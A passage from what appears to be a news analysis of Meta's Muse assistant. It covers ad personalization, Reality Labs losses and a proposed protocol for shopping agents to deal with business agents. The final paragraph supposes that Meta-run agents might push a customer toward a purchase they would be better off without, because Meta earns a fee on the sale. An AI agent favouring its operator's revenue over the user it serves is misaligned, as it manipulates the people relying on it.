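Advertising could be that source. According to the translation, Zuckerberg said users could also connect Muse to Meta's other services to personalize the content and ads they see there. If this connection is off by default, Meta can still keep conversations out of its ad systems until a user turns it on. But Meta would have a reason to encourage people to turn it on, and someone who did so for better Instagram recommendations might not realize that it also affected ads.

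Meta also forecast that the loss at Reality Labs, its devices division, would narrow to about $15 billion in 2027 as it spent less on virtual reality. Zuckerberg said glasses would bring in more subscriptions once they had Muse. He expected that to happen in November, but in early December it was unclear whether any glasses had it.

### Agents that deal with other agents

Zuckerberg wants Muse to buy from businesses through their own agents instead of their websites. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said the company was working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard for this, the Personal Agent Protocol. It would define how customers' and businesses' agents deal with each other securely.

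An agent could then ask a question a shop's website does not answer, such as whether a sofa will fit through a narrow door, and get a reply in seconds. The shop would know it was dealing with an agent, which would remove one of Amazon's complaints about Muse.

Shops may be slow to adopt it. Li expected adoption to be "uneven" because some businesses worry about losing their relationship with customers. Google also has a standard for purchases by agents, which few shops had adopted by May, and a small shop may not want to support both. Shopify could help by adding both for its merchants.

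The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest when Meta runs both agents, because Meta earns a percentage of the sale price. Suppose a customer's Muse asks a furniture shop's Meta Business Agent for a discount on a $900 sofa. If Meta's fee were 3%, a $100 discount would cost it only $3, so it would have little reason to prevent one. But it would lose the whole $27 if the customer didn't buy, so it would have a stronger reason to want the sale to go through, even when the customer would be better off without the sofa.
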